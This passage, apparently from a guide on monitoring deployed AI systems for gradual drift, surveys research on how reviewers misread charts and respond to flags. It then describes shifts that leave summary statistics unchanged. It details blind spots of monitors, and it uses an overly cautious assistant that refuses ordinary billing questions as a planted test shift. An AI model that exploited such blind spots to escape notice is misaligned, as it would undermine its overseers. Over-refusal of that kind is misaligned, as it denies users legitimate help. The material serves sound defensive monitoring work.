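People located the centre well but judged the spread poorly. Newburger and colleagues call the tendency to overestimate it an "umbrella effect", because participants seemed to want the curve to cover all the data. One wrote, "I kept wanting to fit everything in under the bell curve". With box plots, they may have fitted the curve to the box or the whiskers, which leave out some of the data. Larger samples hardly helped. The average error in the standard deviation was 29.4% with 50 values and 28.4% with 200, whereas a computer estimating it from 200 values would typically be off by about 5%. People also overestimate the spread of plain clusters of 10 or 20 dots, so the bias doesn't come only from fitting bell curves.

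A reviewer usually wants to know whether the spread has changed. This bias varied with the width of the distribution, so it wouldn't fully cancel when they compared two charts of the same kind. The average error was 34% for the narrower distributions and 24% for those twice as wide. If all these errors had been overestimates, a doubling of the spread would have looked like an increase of about 85%. The experiment asked people to fit curves, not compare charts, so it didn't measure how well they would notice such a change. A dashboard can print the standard deviation so that reviewers don't have to estimate it by eye.

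One participant complained that "Much of the data was not in a normal distribution!", although every sample came from one. A histogram of 50 values is often lumpy and lopsided by chance, so a reviewer could easily report a change in the distribution's shape that hasn't happened.

The opposite error is also likely, because a histogram can make a real change in the tail almost invisible. In the earlier example, 1% of 1,000 outputs move up by four standard deviations. If the histogram's bars are half a standard deviation wide, the tallest contains nearly 200 outputs, while the ten that moved are spread over several bars with about two in each. On a chart 200 pixels high, those bars would be two pixels high, but the same change stands out clearly in the kurtosis. A strip plot would show each of the ten as a separate mark at the far end, while a box plot like the ones in the experiment would not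 show them at all.

Newburger and colleagues used only normally distributed data, so their study doesn't show how people read skewed distributions. Long and colleagues used skewed density curves (smooth versions of histograms). To separate errors of perception from errors of understanding, they avoided statistical terms. They asked participants to move a ball along the curve until a vertical line through it would divide the area under the curve in half, rather than asking for the median. The model that best explained the answers combined two cues, the division of the area and the highest point of the curve.

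If people do combine these cues, they will misplace the median of a skewed distribution towards its peak. Suppose answer lengths are log-normal with a median of 120 words, and their logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.5. The curve then peaks at about 93 words, so a reviewer would tend to put the median between 93 and 120. If the tail grew longer while the median stayed the same, the peak would move left, and reviewers could think the typical answer had become shorter. Marking the median on the chart avoids this error.

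### Reading a figure over time

Dashboards mostly show a summary figure as a line running from day to day. *Average Estimates in Line Graphs Are Biased Toward Areas of Higher Variability* (Moritz, Padilla and colleagues, 2023) reports a small but consistent bias in how people judge the average of such a line. The study used artificial stock prices that fluctuated more when the price was high, and mirror images that fluctuated more when it was low. In the first experiment, 142 people dragged a horizontal line to where they thought the average was. Their estimates were too high in 68% of trials when the jagged stretches were at the top, and in 27% when they were at the bottom. A likely reason is that a jagged stretch uses more ink than a smooth one covering the same number of days.

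A second experiment with 420 people compared lines with separate points. Adding variability moved the estimates by about 3% of the data's range when participants saw a line, but by only 0.7% when they saw evenly spaced points. If the shop's daily refusals range from 150 to 300, 3% is between four and five refusals. That is far too small to hide a rise from 180 to 240, but it could affect whether someone judges the average to be just above or below a limit. The bias also depends on variability differing between high and low stretches, and refusal counts become only slightly noisier as they rise.

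Moritz and colleagues also cite earlier findings that people using line graphs are better at finding the highest and lowest values than at estimating averages, and that they misjudge the gap between two curves where the curves are steep. The second problem affects any dashboard that draws this year's refusals and last year's as two lines. Both lines rise and fall sharply around the January peak, so a widening gap there would be hard to see. A single line showing the difference between the two years would avoid this problem.

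The insensitivity to skewness that Waskom and colleagues found isn't a problem when the dashboard plots skewness as a line, because the reviewer only has to judge how high a point is on a scale, which people generally do well. The same applies to kurtosis. But reviewers also need to understand what the number means. In the template rollout described earlier, skewness was back at 0 when only half of the answers used the new template. A reviewer could have read the falling line correctly and still wrongly concluded that the outputs had returned to normal. Only eight of the participants in Newburger and colleagues' study had professional experience with statistics. Monitoring staff may have more experience, but a team shouldn't assume that everyone who receives the report knows what a skewness of 0.55 means.

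### Slow change blindness

People can miss a large change in full view if it happens slowly enough. Psychologists call this slow change blindness and have found it for colours, rotating scenes, and the expression or age of a face. In *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli*, Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024) made 20-second cartoon videos in which a large central object, such as a car, faded from one colour to another over 16 seconds. The researchers told viewers to look for changes, and included one to three quick changes in each video so that they could ask about changes without revealing the slow one. The videos reliably produced slow change blindness, even when participants watched several in a row. Yet the same colours were easy to tell apart when they alternated abruptly, so the change was large enough to see.

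Frey and Whitney (2026) investigated why this happens in *Slow change blindness from serial dependence*. Each online participant watched a cartoon couch slowly change hue for a random time of up to 40 seconds, without knowing that it could change, and then picked its current colour from a colour wheel. In one experiment with 198 participants, the couch was still on the screen when the question appeared, but 78.3% said afterwards that they had noticed no change. On average, their answers moved only 0.35 degrees for each degree the hue had moved. People who watched for the full 40 seconds chose roughly the colour the couch had been 27 seconds earlier. In an earlier version, where the couch disappeared before participants answered, the lag was about 13 seconds.

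Frey and Whitney attribute the errors to serial dependence, a tendency to see an object as more like its recent past than it really is. The error grew as the change continued, whereas a fixed delay in perception, the simpler explanation they considered, would have kept it constant. Serial dependence has much the same effect as a rolling reference window, because in both cases the comparison is with a recent past that has itself been changing.

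In a further experiment with 185 participants, the couch turned into a boat of the same hue at the moment the question appeared. The answers followed the boat's true hue closely, whereas errors that came only from a habit of answering conservatively should have been just as large as they were for the couch. When asked, 53.0% of participants said they had noticed a change, but that percentage may be inflated because, as Frey and Whitney acknowledge, some of them may have meant the couch becoming a boat. Twelve people who completed many trials in a laboratory, and so knew that the colour would change, still chose earlier colours.

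These results do not apply directly to a reviewer who misses a slow rise in refusals across daily reports. Frey and Whitney estimate that the influence of the past reaches back roughly 20 seconds, while the reports arrive 24 hours apart. Each report is also a separate object, and the boat experiment suggests that a break between objects weakens the effect. Finally, the reports contain printed numbers, so a reviewer won't see today's 195 as 190 just because yesterday's figure was 190.

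Ordinary change blindness is a closer match. In those experiments, viewers miss a sudden change because it coincides with an interruption, such as a brief blank screen or an eye movement. The change would normally attract attention automatically, but after an interruption the viewer has to remember the earlier scene and compare it with the new one. A reviewer comparing today's report with yesterday's has the same task after a much longer interruption. Because gradual shift barely shows from one day to the next, the useful comparison is with a report from three months ago, which the reviewer is unlikely to remember in detail.

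Slow change blindness is more relevant when a reviewer watches a change unfold continuously. Some dashboards can animate a histogram, and a year of daily histograms played in 40 seconds would closely resemble the couch experiment. The effect applies less clearly to reading answers in date order. At 240 words a minute, a 120-word answer takes 30 seconds to read, so an influence lasting 20 seconds would barely carry over from one answer to the next. The reviewer would still have to remember earlier answers, though. They could avoid this by reading answers from the reference and current windows in pairs, without knowing which is which.

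### Which displays to choose

The evidence supports several choices, but most of it comes from cartoons, coloured shapes and artificial data. In the table, "Tested" means that an experiment compared the options directly, but none of these experiments involved a monitoring team.

| Display choice | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Plot daily figures as separate points instead of a jagged line | Tested | Moritz and colleagues: less bias in estimated averages |
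| Use a strip plot if people must judge spread by eye | Tested | Newburger and colleagues: smallest error, with normal data only |
| Print the mean, median and standard deviation on the chart | Inferred | People make sizeable errors when they estimate spread |
| Show the reference next to the present | Partly tested | Frey and colleagues: abrupt alternation made colour differences obvious |
| Plot the difference between two periods as one line | Inferred | People misjudge gaps between steep curves |
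| Plot skewness and kurtosis as figures over time, with an explanation | Inferred | People judge height more reliably than shape |
| Show the number of outputs beyond a fixed limit | Inferred | Khvostov and colleagues: people reported frequencies well |
| Plot a long history | Inferred | A trend becomes clearer faster than the noise grows |

Showing a reference chart next to the current one helps only if both use the same axes. If the software rescales the vertical axis every day to fit the data, a month at 240 refusals a day can look just like a month at 180. The two histograms should also have the same intervals and the same number of outputs, because a histogram of 50 answers will look rougher than one of 10,000 even when nothing has changed. The reference should come from the fixed window rather than from last week.

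A longer chart makes a steady trend easier to distinguish from chance, and tripling the chart's length makes the trend about five times clearer. With the earlier drift of 0.02 standard errors a day, the slope of the best-fitting straight line over the last 30 days would typically be about one of its own standard errors from zero, so a reviewer could hardly distinguish it from chance. Over 90 days, it would be about five. These figures assume that the days are independent, and they measure how much evidence the chart contains, not how much of it a person sees. A year of daily points may look cluttered, so a team could plot weekly averages for the year and show the last 30 days in a separate panel, where sudden breaks would be visible.

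Some visualization researchers recommend showing individual data points as well as summaries. Newburger and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw the full data were no more accurate than those who saw summaries, but were less confident and less inclined to draw all-or-nothing conclusions. That caution could help a reviewer who tends to treat every fluctuation as a shift, but it could also make another reviewer too hesitant to report a real one. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be greater in monitoring.

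When a team isn't sure whether a histogram's shape has really changed, it could use a lineup, which Newburger and colleagues also describe. A lineup mixes the real chart with others made from artificial data that contain no change. The shop's team could make 19 histograms by drawing random sets of whole days from the reference window, each with about as many answers as the current month, and shuffle this month's histogram among them. A colleague who hasn't seen the data then picks the one that looks most different. If nothing has changed, the colleague will pick the current month about one time in 20, so a correct pick is fairly good evidence that the difference is more than random variation between samples. Lineups take too long for daily use, but they would suit a quarterly review or a flag that two reviewers interpret differently.

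## How reviewers judge change and respond to flags

A reviewer who reads a chart correctly still has to decide whether the movement means that the assistant has changed. The right answer depends on the figure, how noisy it is, and how often real changes happen. Psychologists have studied how people combine these three things, mostly using coloured balls and artificial charts.

### Drawing balls from a changing urn

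Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, reduced the problem to a simple game. A computer drew ten balls, one at a time, from an urn containing mostly red balls. Before each draw, it might switch permanently to an urn containing mostly blue ones. After each draw, participants estimated the probability that the switch had already happened. Throughout the game, participants could see on screen the chance of a switch before each draw, which ranged from 2% to 20%, and the mix of colours in each urn. The ratio of red to blue balls was 60:40, 75:25 or 90:10 in the first urn and the reverse in the second.

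Because participants had all the relevant information, the researchers could compare their estimates with the correct ones from Bayes' rule. Let p be the probability so far that the switch has happened, q the chance of a switch before each draw, and d the ratio of the two colours (1.5, 3 or 9). Before the next ball appears, p rises to

p′ = p + (1 − p)q.

A blue ball then multiplies the odds p′/(1 − p′) by d, and a red ball divides them by d.

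Suppose the first two balls are both blue. With a 2% chance of a switch and a 60:40 mix, the probability that the urn has changed is 7%. With a 20% chance and a 90:10 mix, it is 96%. Someone who answered 50% both times would have overreacted in the first case and underreacted in the second. Massey and Wu predicted this pattern and called it system neglect, meaning that people respond mainly to the signals they see and too little to the system that produces them. People should therefore overreact most when signals are noisy and changes are rare, and underreact most when signals are precise and changes are common.

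The prediction is relative. In the first study, the 40 participants underreacted in 11 of the 12 combinations. In the most precise and least stable one, a blue ball typically raised their estimates by 11.6 percentage points, compared with 23.1 under Bayes' rule. In the noisiest and most stable one, it raised them by 2.2 points, compared with 5.6. The pattern also appeared in a second study, which matched the correct answers across settings so that random errors in the estimates couldn't produce it by themselves.

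Outright overreaction was much clearer in the third study, where 50 people only had to predict the colour of the next ball. They changed their predictions 42% more often than they would have by following Bayes' rule. Ideally, they would have first predicted blue when the correct probability of a switch reached 50%. On average, they did so at 11% in the noisiest and most stable setting, and at 90% in the most precise and least stable one. The third study is probably the better guide to how a reviewer behaves when they must either report a change or say nothing, because that choice is more like predicting a colour than estimating a probability.

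In *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, Wang, Wu and Wu repeated the estimation task with 30 people in a brain scanner. Participants behaved as if a 1% chance of a switch were 3.7% and a 10% chance were 6.5%, so they treated a tenfold difference as less than twofold. People's sensitivity to the precision of the signals and their sensitivity to the chance of a switch were associated with activity in different parts of the brain, and were uncorrelated across people. A reviewer who allows properly for noise may therefore still misjudge how rare changes are.

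According to the journal's assessment of the paper, other mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. For example, people might treat each setting as closer to the experiment's average setting than it was. The learning study described below counts against this explanation, because each participant saw only one setting and the pattern still appeared.

### Where monitoring fits

Daily monitoring most resembles the experimental conditions with noisy signals and a stable process, where people are most likely to overreact. If an assistant changes about once in two years, the chance of a change on any given day is about 0.14%, far below the lowest value in any of these experiments. The signals are also noisy. After ten days of the slow drift from the earlier sections, 0.02 standard errors a day, a count of 200 refusals is only 1.3 times as likely as it would be without the drift. This is weaker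 evidence than a ball from the 60:40 urn.

A monthly report averages over 30 days, so it is far more precise than a daily one, and the chance of a change within the period is higher, at about 4%. Both differences bring the task closer to the conditions in which people underreact. A team that investigates every odd day but dismisses a clear monthly trend would make both errors that Massey and Wu describe.

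Their idea came from Griffin and Tversky (1992), who distinguished the strength of evidence (how extreme it looks) from its weight (how reliable it is). Suppose a coin is biased either 70% towards heads or 70% towards tails. People find four heads in five flips more convincing than 32 heads in 60, but the longer series is better evidence of a bias towards heads, because heads lead by four instead of three. The distinction bears even more directly on gradual shift. One day with 220 refusals will probably strike a reviewer more than 60 days averaging 187. Yet the single day is three standard errors above normal, while the 60-day average is nearly four of its own standard errors above, if the days are independent.

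All three of Massey and Wu's studies and the replication used a single abrupt switch. A participant who reacted strongly to two blue balls might not react at all if the urn's contents changed by one ball a day. A forecasting study by Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011) did find system neglect when the underlying level changed continuously. But forecasting the next value is a different task from noticing how far a series has moved from its starting point, and we can't tell from these experiments how often people would miss a slow shift.

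### Does practice help?

Professional reviewers do this work for months, so they might learn to avoid these errors. Li, Massey and Wu (2013), in *Learning to Detect Change*, gave 240 people 20 rounds of the urn task in a single setting and revealed after each round when the switch had happened. Participants' earnings, which depended on accuracy, rose from 84.2% to 86.6% of what a perfect Bayesian would have earned. The pattern of over- and underreaction weakened but didn't disappear.

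People learned most when signals were precise or changes were frequent. When signals were noisiest and the probability of a switch was 5%, they got slightly worse, though the decline could be due to chance. Li and colleagues suggest that inconsistent feedback is the cause. In a noisy setting, a red ball often follows a blue one and seems to contradict it. The frequency of such contradictions explained 40% of the variation in learning between settings, but this is weak evidence because there were only 12 settings.

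Monitoring reviewers get poor feedback on their judgments. A day with 200 refusals is usually followed by a more ordinary one, whether or not a drift has begun, and nobody tells the reviewer afterwards what the assistant was doing. Even a reviewer with years of experience may therefore have had little chance to learn from it.

### When one day resembles the next

Busy or difficult days tend to follow one another, which makes a CUSUM raise many more false flags. People reading charts have the same difficulty. In *Change detection under autocorrelation* (Speekenbrink, Twyman and Harvey, 2012), 50 participants played trainee flood engineers. Each saw 60 charts of hourly water levels over 50 hours and said whether the level had risen permanently in that time. Half the charts contained an abrupt rise. The researchers varied the correlation between one hour's random fluctuation and the next.

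| Correlation between consecutive hours | Real rises reported | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 6% |
| 0.4 | 76% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 77% | 24% |

The false alarm rate quadrupled, while the share of real rises that people found hardly changed. When fluctuations persist, one large random jump keeps the line high for several hours and looks like a real rise. Participants seem to have picked out the most likely jump by eye and compared it with the overall scatter, without allowing for this persistence. A statistical model that allowed for persistence found 92% of the rises across this experiment and a second one, but raised false alarms on 16% of the unchanged charts.

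The participants had two advantages over a monitoring team. The rises were large, averaging more than three times the standard deviation of the random disturbances, and the participants knew that half of the charts contained one. If only one monthly chart in 50 contained a real change, and a reviewer performed as these participants did, about 6% of the reviewer's reports of a change would be correct at a correlation of 0.8, and about 20% at a correlation of zero. Reviewers who knew how rare changes were would presumably report fewer, but system neglect suggests that they wouldn't adjust enough.

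Speekenbrink and colleagues also summarize two older studies with conflicting results on which error is more common. In one, people missed 48% of changes and raised false alarms on 33% of unchanged series. In the other, false alarms typically exceeded 40% and misses were around 10%. The first study used real data and relied on a low-power statistical test to decide which changes were genuine, so some responses counted as errors may have been correct. The team could reduce false alarms caused by dependence between days by showing reviewers the forecast errors described in the section on flags, which remove much of that dependence.

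### Standards that move with the material

Many reviewers judge the answers themselves rather than a figure. They decide, for example, whether an answer is rude, evasive or acceptable, and their standards may shift as the answers change.

In the four laboratory studies in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009), participants checked other people's estimates, which became inflated either gradually or all at once. They were less likely to criticize cheating that developed gradually. If people monitoring an AI system behave the same way, a reviewer who approved last month's slightly evasive answers might also approve this month's slightly more evasive ones.

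However, the paper is among those covered by Many Co-Authors' *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, a page where co-authors can disclose whether Gino was involved in collecting the data and explain a decision to retract or not. Until an independent group repeats the studies, a monitoring team should treat them as a reason to test its own reviewers, not as an estimate of how much those reviewers would miss.

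Standards can also shift when the bad cases become rarer. Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people dots ranging from mostly blue to mostly purple. *When experience does not promote expertise* reports that once blue dots became infrequent, people were more likely to call purple ones blue. A later experiment, *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness*, found that people's judgements of what counts as mental illness widened in the same way, though the effects were small.

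Such widening could hide an improvement. Suppose the shop's engineers cut the share of curt answers from 10% to 5% over six months. If reviewers gradually start to count brisk but polite answers as curt, their reports might still show 8%. The reverse effect, if it exists, would be more dangerous. Reviewers would grow more tolerant as curt answers became common, so their counts would understate the increase.

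Research on searching for rare targets has usually found the opposite effect. When targets are rare, people generally become more reluctant to report one, so they miss more. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks contain a target. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a 2025 study of people looking for cancerous blood cells, describes both effects as reliable. It explains that when people don't know in advance how common the targets are, feedback after each case can determine which effect occurs.

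Expertise may matter too. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts were more willing to report a fracture when fractures were common, while novices were more willing when fractures were rare. A team therefore can't predict from the literature whether its reviewers will become stricter or more lenient as a problem becomes rarer. It also can't count on feedback to correct them. *When experience does not promote expertise* found that feedback shifted the criteria of people checking identity documents when genuine and fake documents weren't equally common, and did not recommend feedback as a remedy.

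The team can instead measure the change in reviewers' standards by mixing a few old answers with settled grades into each batch, just as the anchors described earlier reveal changes in a judge model. If reviewers called 20 of 100 such answers curt in January and 35 of the same 100 in June, their standard has changed. Reviewers shouldn't know which answers are old, and the team should rotate them from a large stock so that nobody remembers the previous grade. Including enough clearly curt answers also keeps reviewers from seeing them too rarely, however few the assistant produces.

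### From thousands of alerts to a ranked list

Software can apply the same standard every day, but how reviewers act on its flags depends partly on how many they get. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring at Delphi, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University that collects data on cases, hospitalizations and deaths. Its three reviewers check up to five million data points a day for outbreaks and reporting errors.

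Delphi first tried flagging values far from a rolling average. This produced tens of thousands of alerts a day, and the reviewers stopped using them. They went back to browsing the data by hand, guided by intuition or what they had heard on the news, and missed important events, particularly in small regions. Grouping the alerts didn't solve the problem, because nobody knew in advance which grouping would be useful, and some groupings hid important data.

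The researchers found that fixed limits caused a problem beyond the number of alerts. When a reviewer opened several alerts and saw nothing interesting, the reviewer couldn't tell whether it was a quiet day or the limits were wrong. The reviewer also couldn't tell when to stop, because an alert gave no indication of whether the next one was likely to be more important.

Their replacement ranks data points instead of applying a limit. Software scores each point by how far it departs from what was expected and lists the largest departures first. Reviewers work down the list and can stop when the items no longer seem worth the time. The researchers also added filters, a map, summary panels, and a display of how each score had changed as the data were revised.

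In a three-month evaluation, reviewers recorded up to 49 events per session, compared with one or two when they browsed by hand. They recorded 54 times as many events per minute. The complete system was only about five times as fast as the ranked list without the new interface, so the list alone had already helped a great deal. As the researchers added features, reviewers also spent more time on each row and began to record patterns connecting several events, such as repeated spikes in respiratory illness across counties in Puerto Rico.

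The paper's summary presents the 54-fold gain as an improvement over alert-based methods, but the reviewers had already given up on alerts and were browsing by hand. A well-tuned set of alerts might have done much better than manual browsing. The evaluation compared successive periods, so some of the difference could come from changes in the data, and some of the people who designed the system also reviewed the data. More importantly, nobody counted the events that reviewers missed. Recording 49 events is an improvement only if they were worth recording and the list did not keep reviewers from seeing more important ones. The reviewers made no corrections to their records during the evaluation, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't show whether they missed any events.

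For gradual shift, the most important choice is which statistic the list is ranked by. Suppose a dashboard has 200 independent, normally distributed figures, and the mean of one has drifted by 0.02 standard errors a day for 36 days, a total of 0.72. If the software ranks the figures by how unusual today's values are, the drifting one has about an 11% chance of being in the top ten, compared with 5% for an unchanged figure. If it ranks them by their CUSUMs, a drifting figure whose CUSUM has reached 5 will be near the top, because on average only one or two of the others will be higher. Reviewers who work from a ranked list therefore still need a statistic that accumulates evidence.

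A ranked list also has no false alarm rate, because something is always at the top, even when nothing has changed. The team could keep a strict limit for changes that need an immediate response and use the ranking to decide how reviewers spend the rest of their time. Reviewers should also open a few randomly chosen items from lower down to find out what the ranking misses.

### Trusting flags too little or too much

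Ignoring flags can be reasonable when most of them are false. If a single CUSUM chart raises a false flag every 465 days and the assistant really changes once every two years, the chart would produce about eight false flags and five real ones over ten years, so each flag would deserve a careful look. A dashboard with 200 figures on ordinary three-sigma limits would raise about 197 false flags a year. If it also raised five real ones, only one flag in 40 would be real. A reviewer who closed every flag unread would be right more than 97% of the time but would miss all five real flags.

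System neglect implies that reviewers won't distinguish enough between these two dashboards, because a flag looks the same on both and only the systems behind them differ. Stating the false alarm rate may not be enough, since Massey and Wu's participants could see the equivalent numbers throughout and still showed system neglect. The team could instead print the chart's record next to each flag, such as "2 of the last 11 flags from this chart were real". This does part of the calculation for the reviewer, but the experiments didn't test whether it helps.

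People can also trust software too much. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (Marai, Baaden and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 clinicians unconditionally trusted predictions from a medical AI system, including some that its developers knew were wrong. The system could show the similar past patients behind each prediction, but users who hadn't helped to build it didn't use this feature or see its value. These are anecdotes from the researchers' own projects, not experimental results, but they suggest that reviewers won't necessarily read an explanation attached to a flag.

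Reviewers who rely too much on flags could treat a day without any as proof that nothing has changed. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a preprint on undetected failures in AI systems, reports that developers noticed a change in GPT-4's behaviour in 2023 and discussed it in forums about 168 hours after it began, and that no monitoring alert had gone off. The preprint doesn't show that flags had made anyone less attentive. But a reviewer who reads answers only after a flag would have missed such a change, so reviewers should also read some answers on days without flags.

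### Testing reviewers with planted shifts

The experiments above don't show whether reviewers notice a slow shift in an AI system's outputs when given statistical moments or flags, and nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests this. Recent studies test only the software. Saeed and colleagues measured how often automatic alarms detected changes in language-model decisions. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compared two software toolkits on aerial and satellite images and found that detection generally improved as the window grew. If reviewers look only at flagged cases, the software's detection rate is at best an upper limit on what they will catch.

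An operator can run the missing experiment on archived outputs, without sending customers any altered answers. The shop's team could assemble 90-day series from its archive by shuffling whole weeks, which preserves weekday patterns but breaks up any real drift. It would then add a shift to half of the series and leave the other half unchanged as controls. To create the shift, the team could have an overly cautious version of the assistant answer the same archived questions, then substitute these answers for a share of the originals that grows by half a percentage point a day. The starting day should vary across the series, or reviewers will learn when to expect the shift.

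The team would then randomly assign reviewers to four groups. Each group should get the same daily sample of answers and the same amount of time to read it, because otherwise differences in the sample or the time could explain a difference between groups.

| Group | What reviewers get besides the sample of answers |
|---|---|
| Raw samples | Nothing |
| Moments | Daily charts of mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis |
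| Flags | A notice whenever a chart crosses its limit, without the charts |
| Both | The charts and the notices |

Reviewers would work through the days in order and could report a change at any point. The team should decide beforehand what counts as a hit. A sensible rule would count a report only if it comes after the shift begins and describes the shift roughly correctly, such as "more refusals of ordinary billing questions". Otherwise, a reviewer who reports vague unease in every series would score 100%. For the same reason, the team should always present the hit rate alongside the share of unshifted series in which the reviewer reported a change. Reports made before a planted shift begins also count as false reports.

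The average detection delay can be misleading. If one group finds only the obvious shifts and another also finds several subtle ones, the first may have the shorter average delay even though it did worse. It is fairer to compare the share of all planted shifts that each group correctly reported within 20, 40 and 60 days of the shift's start.

Each group needs about 58 reviewers, each judging one shifted series, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between detection rates of 50% and 75% at the 5% significance level. This count excludes the unshifted control series, so each reviewer would also have to judge one, or the team would need twice as many people. Comparing several groups requires a stricter significance level. With a Bonferroni correction, comparing each of the three assisted groups with the raw-samples group requires about 78 reviewers per group, and comparing every pair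 of groups requires about 90.

Half of all reviewers get flags and half don't, and the same is true of moments. If flags help equally with and without moments, the team can use its reviewers more efficiently by comparing everyone who gets flags with everyone who doesn't. With 58 reviewers in each group, this puts 116 people on each side, enough to distinguish 50% from 68%. Finding out whether flags and moments work especially well together would take a much larger experiment.

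Few companies have even 232 reviewers, but each person can judge several series. Two judgements by one person give less information than one judgement from each of two people, because a careful reviewer tends to do well on every series. If each reviewer judges six shifted series and the correlation between one person's results is 0.2, the six judgements give about as much information as three independent ones, and the team would need about 20 reviewers per group instead of 58. But reviewers who have found two planted shifts will look harder for a third, so the team should randomize the order of the series and check whether the groups also differ on the first series alone.

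If the planted shift is so large that every reviewer finds it, or so small that nobody does, the four groups will look the same however useful the displays are. To avoid this, the team should run a pilot and adjust the shift's size until about half of the reviewers in the raw-samples group find it.

The experiment can also measure how people respond to flags. With the usual CUSUM limit on a single chart, only about one unshifted series in six will contain a false flag over 90 days, which gives reviewers few opportunities to reject one. The team could insert false flags into some unshifted series and see how often reviewers accept them. It could also remove the flags from some shifted series. If the flags group then finds fewer shifts in those series than the raw-samples group, which never expected flags, the flags have made its reviewers less attentive.

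Because half of the series contain a shift, the results will probably overstate how vigilant reviewers are in ordinary work, where changes are rare. A team can check this by occasionally planting a shift in the review copy of live data, without announcing the date. Staff should know about these tests, and one manager should keep a sealed record of each so that the team doesn't withdraw a product over a planted shift. If reviewers escalate the shift, the manager ends the test and records how long they took. The team should keep the original data unchanged, since a real shift could begin during the test.

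Live tests accumulate slowly, so a team can't be sure its monitoring works after one year of perfect results. If the team plants one shift a quarter, reviewers who find only half of such shifts still have a one-in-16 chance of finding all four.

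## Shifts that leave the summaries unchanged

If reviewers miss a planted shift, the charts may be at fault, because some shifts don't change any of the plotted figures. A better statistic would reveal some of these shifts. Others aren't visible in the outputs themselves, so only someone who knows the correct answers can find them.

### Same moments, different shape

Suppose a judge model grades each answer, and in the reference window the grades are normally distributed with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. Then the judge starts giving only three grades, 52.7, 70 and 87.3. In standard deviations from the mean, these are −√3, 0 and √3. If their probabilities are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, the moments are

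mean = (−√3)/6 + 0 + (√3)/6 = 0

variance = 3/6 + 0 + 3/6 = 1

skewness = (−3√3)/6 + 0 + (3√3)/6 = 0

kurtosis = 9/6 + 0 + 9/6 = 3.

A standard normal distribution has the same four values, so none of the four charts would change, even though two-thirds of the answers now get the same grade.

*Improving MLMC for SDEs with application to the Langevin equation* (2014), a paper on simulating random processes, uses this three-point distribution in place of normal random numbers because a computer can generate it faster. Its first five moments match those of the normal distribution, and its sixth is 9 instead of 15. Plotting the sixth moment as well would hardly help, because with 1,000 outputs the difference is less than two standard errors of about 3.2 each. The paper also gives a four-point distribution that matches the normal up to the seventh moment. In general, n well-chosen values can match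 the first 2n − 1 moments, so no finite list of moments rules out a change of shape.

A test that compares the whole distributions easily distinguishes the two sets of grades. Half of the normal grades lie below the mean, compared with a sixth of the three-point grades, so the largest gap between the cumulative curves is 1/2 − 1/6, or 33 percentage points. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would nearly always detect this gap with only 50 outputs in each window. A histogram would also show the difference clearly.

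The change can also be gradual. If a share f of the grades comes from the three-point distribution and the rest from the normal one, all four moments stay the same for every f from 0 to 1. The charts therefore stay flat throughout the transition, while the gap between the cumulative curves grows as f/3. With 10,000 outputs in each window, the gap reaches the test's 5% limit of about 1.9 percentage points when f is just under 6%.

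A shift is unlikely to leave the summary statistics exactly the same by accident, but a control chart raises no flag as long as they stay within its limits. For 1,000 normally distributed outputs, the three-sigma limits for kurtosis are about 2.5 and 3.5, and distributions of many different shapes fall within that range.

The best-known demonstration of this problem is Anscombe's quartet, published by Francis Anscombe in 1973. Its four sets of eleven (x, y) points have nearly identical means, standard deviations and correlations. When plotted, one set is a noisy line and another is a smooth curve. The third is a straight line with one outlier, and in the fourth all the points but one share the same x value. Skewness and kurtosis would have helped tell the sets apart. The kurtosis of the y values is 2.2 for the noisy line and 5.1 for the line with the outlier, though neither figure is reliable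 with only eleven points.

Anscombe didn't explain how he made his data, but later researchers found ways to produce such sets. Matejka and Fitzmaurice (2017), in *Same Stats, Different Graphs*, start with any set of points and repeatedly move a few of them slightly at random. They keep each change only if the chosen statistics still agree to two decimal places, and they favour moves that bring points closer to a target shape. After 200,000 rounds, which take about ten minutes on a laptop, a shapeless cloud has become a star or a set of parallel lines. They also turned the "Datasaurus", Alberto Cairo's plot of a dinosaur, into twelve other pictures with the same summary statistics.

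The robust statistics recommended earlier for heavy-tailed scores have the same weakness. Matejka and Fitzmaurice also made datasets with matching medians, interquartile ranges and rank correlations, and six clearly different distributions with identical box plots. When they added a Kolmogorov–Smirnov check to the rule for accepting moves, the points stayed close to their original pattern.

Van Wageningen, Telea and Mchedlidze (2026), in *Same Stats, Different Graphs Made Simple and Fast by Linear Transformations*, showed that no search is necessary. They shift, stretch and shear a picture so that its means, standard deviations and correlation exactly match the target values. For a single score, this means subtracting the old mean, multiplying by the ratio of the standard deviations and adding the new mean. Almost any distribution can therefore be given any mean and standard deviation. Shifting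 and stretching a single score doesn't change its skewness or kurtosis (unless the stretch reverses the scale), so those two figures add some protection.

### Same outputs, different truth

A whole-distribution test still uses only the outputs, and their distribution can stay the same while more of them become wrong. Suppose the shop uses a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, to mark suspicious refund claims. It marks 100 of 1,000 claims a day, or 10%. At first 80 of the 100 are fraudulent, so its precision (the share of marked claims that are fraudulent) is 80%. A year later it still marks 100 claims a day, but only 50 are fraudulent, and the number from honest customers has risen from 20 to 50.

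The system outputs "marked" for 10% of claims in both periods. No statistic of the outputs alone can reveal the problem, just as none could when the shop shortened its refund period without updating the assistant's documents.

Comparing the claims themselves may help if fraudsters have changed how they write. But it can't show how many marks are wrong, and it can't detect a change in which claims are true if customers send the same mix of claims.

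Staff can measure precision directly with a labelled audit, in which they investigate a random sample of claims and record whether each is honest. Among 50 marked claims, they would find about 25 honest ones instead of ten, a difference of more than five standard deviations. A slow decline takes longer to detect. If staff check 20 marked claims a day, each week's precision has a standard error of about 3.4 points. If precision falls by 0.2 points a day, the weekly figure will typically take nearly eight weeks to fall by three standard errors, and precision will by then be about 70%.

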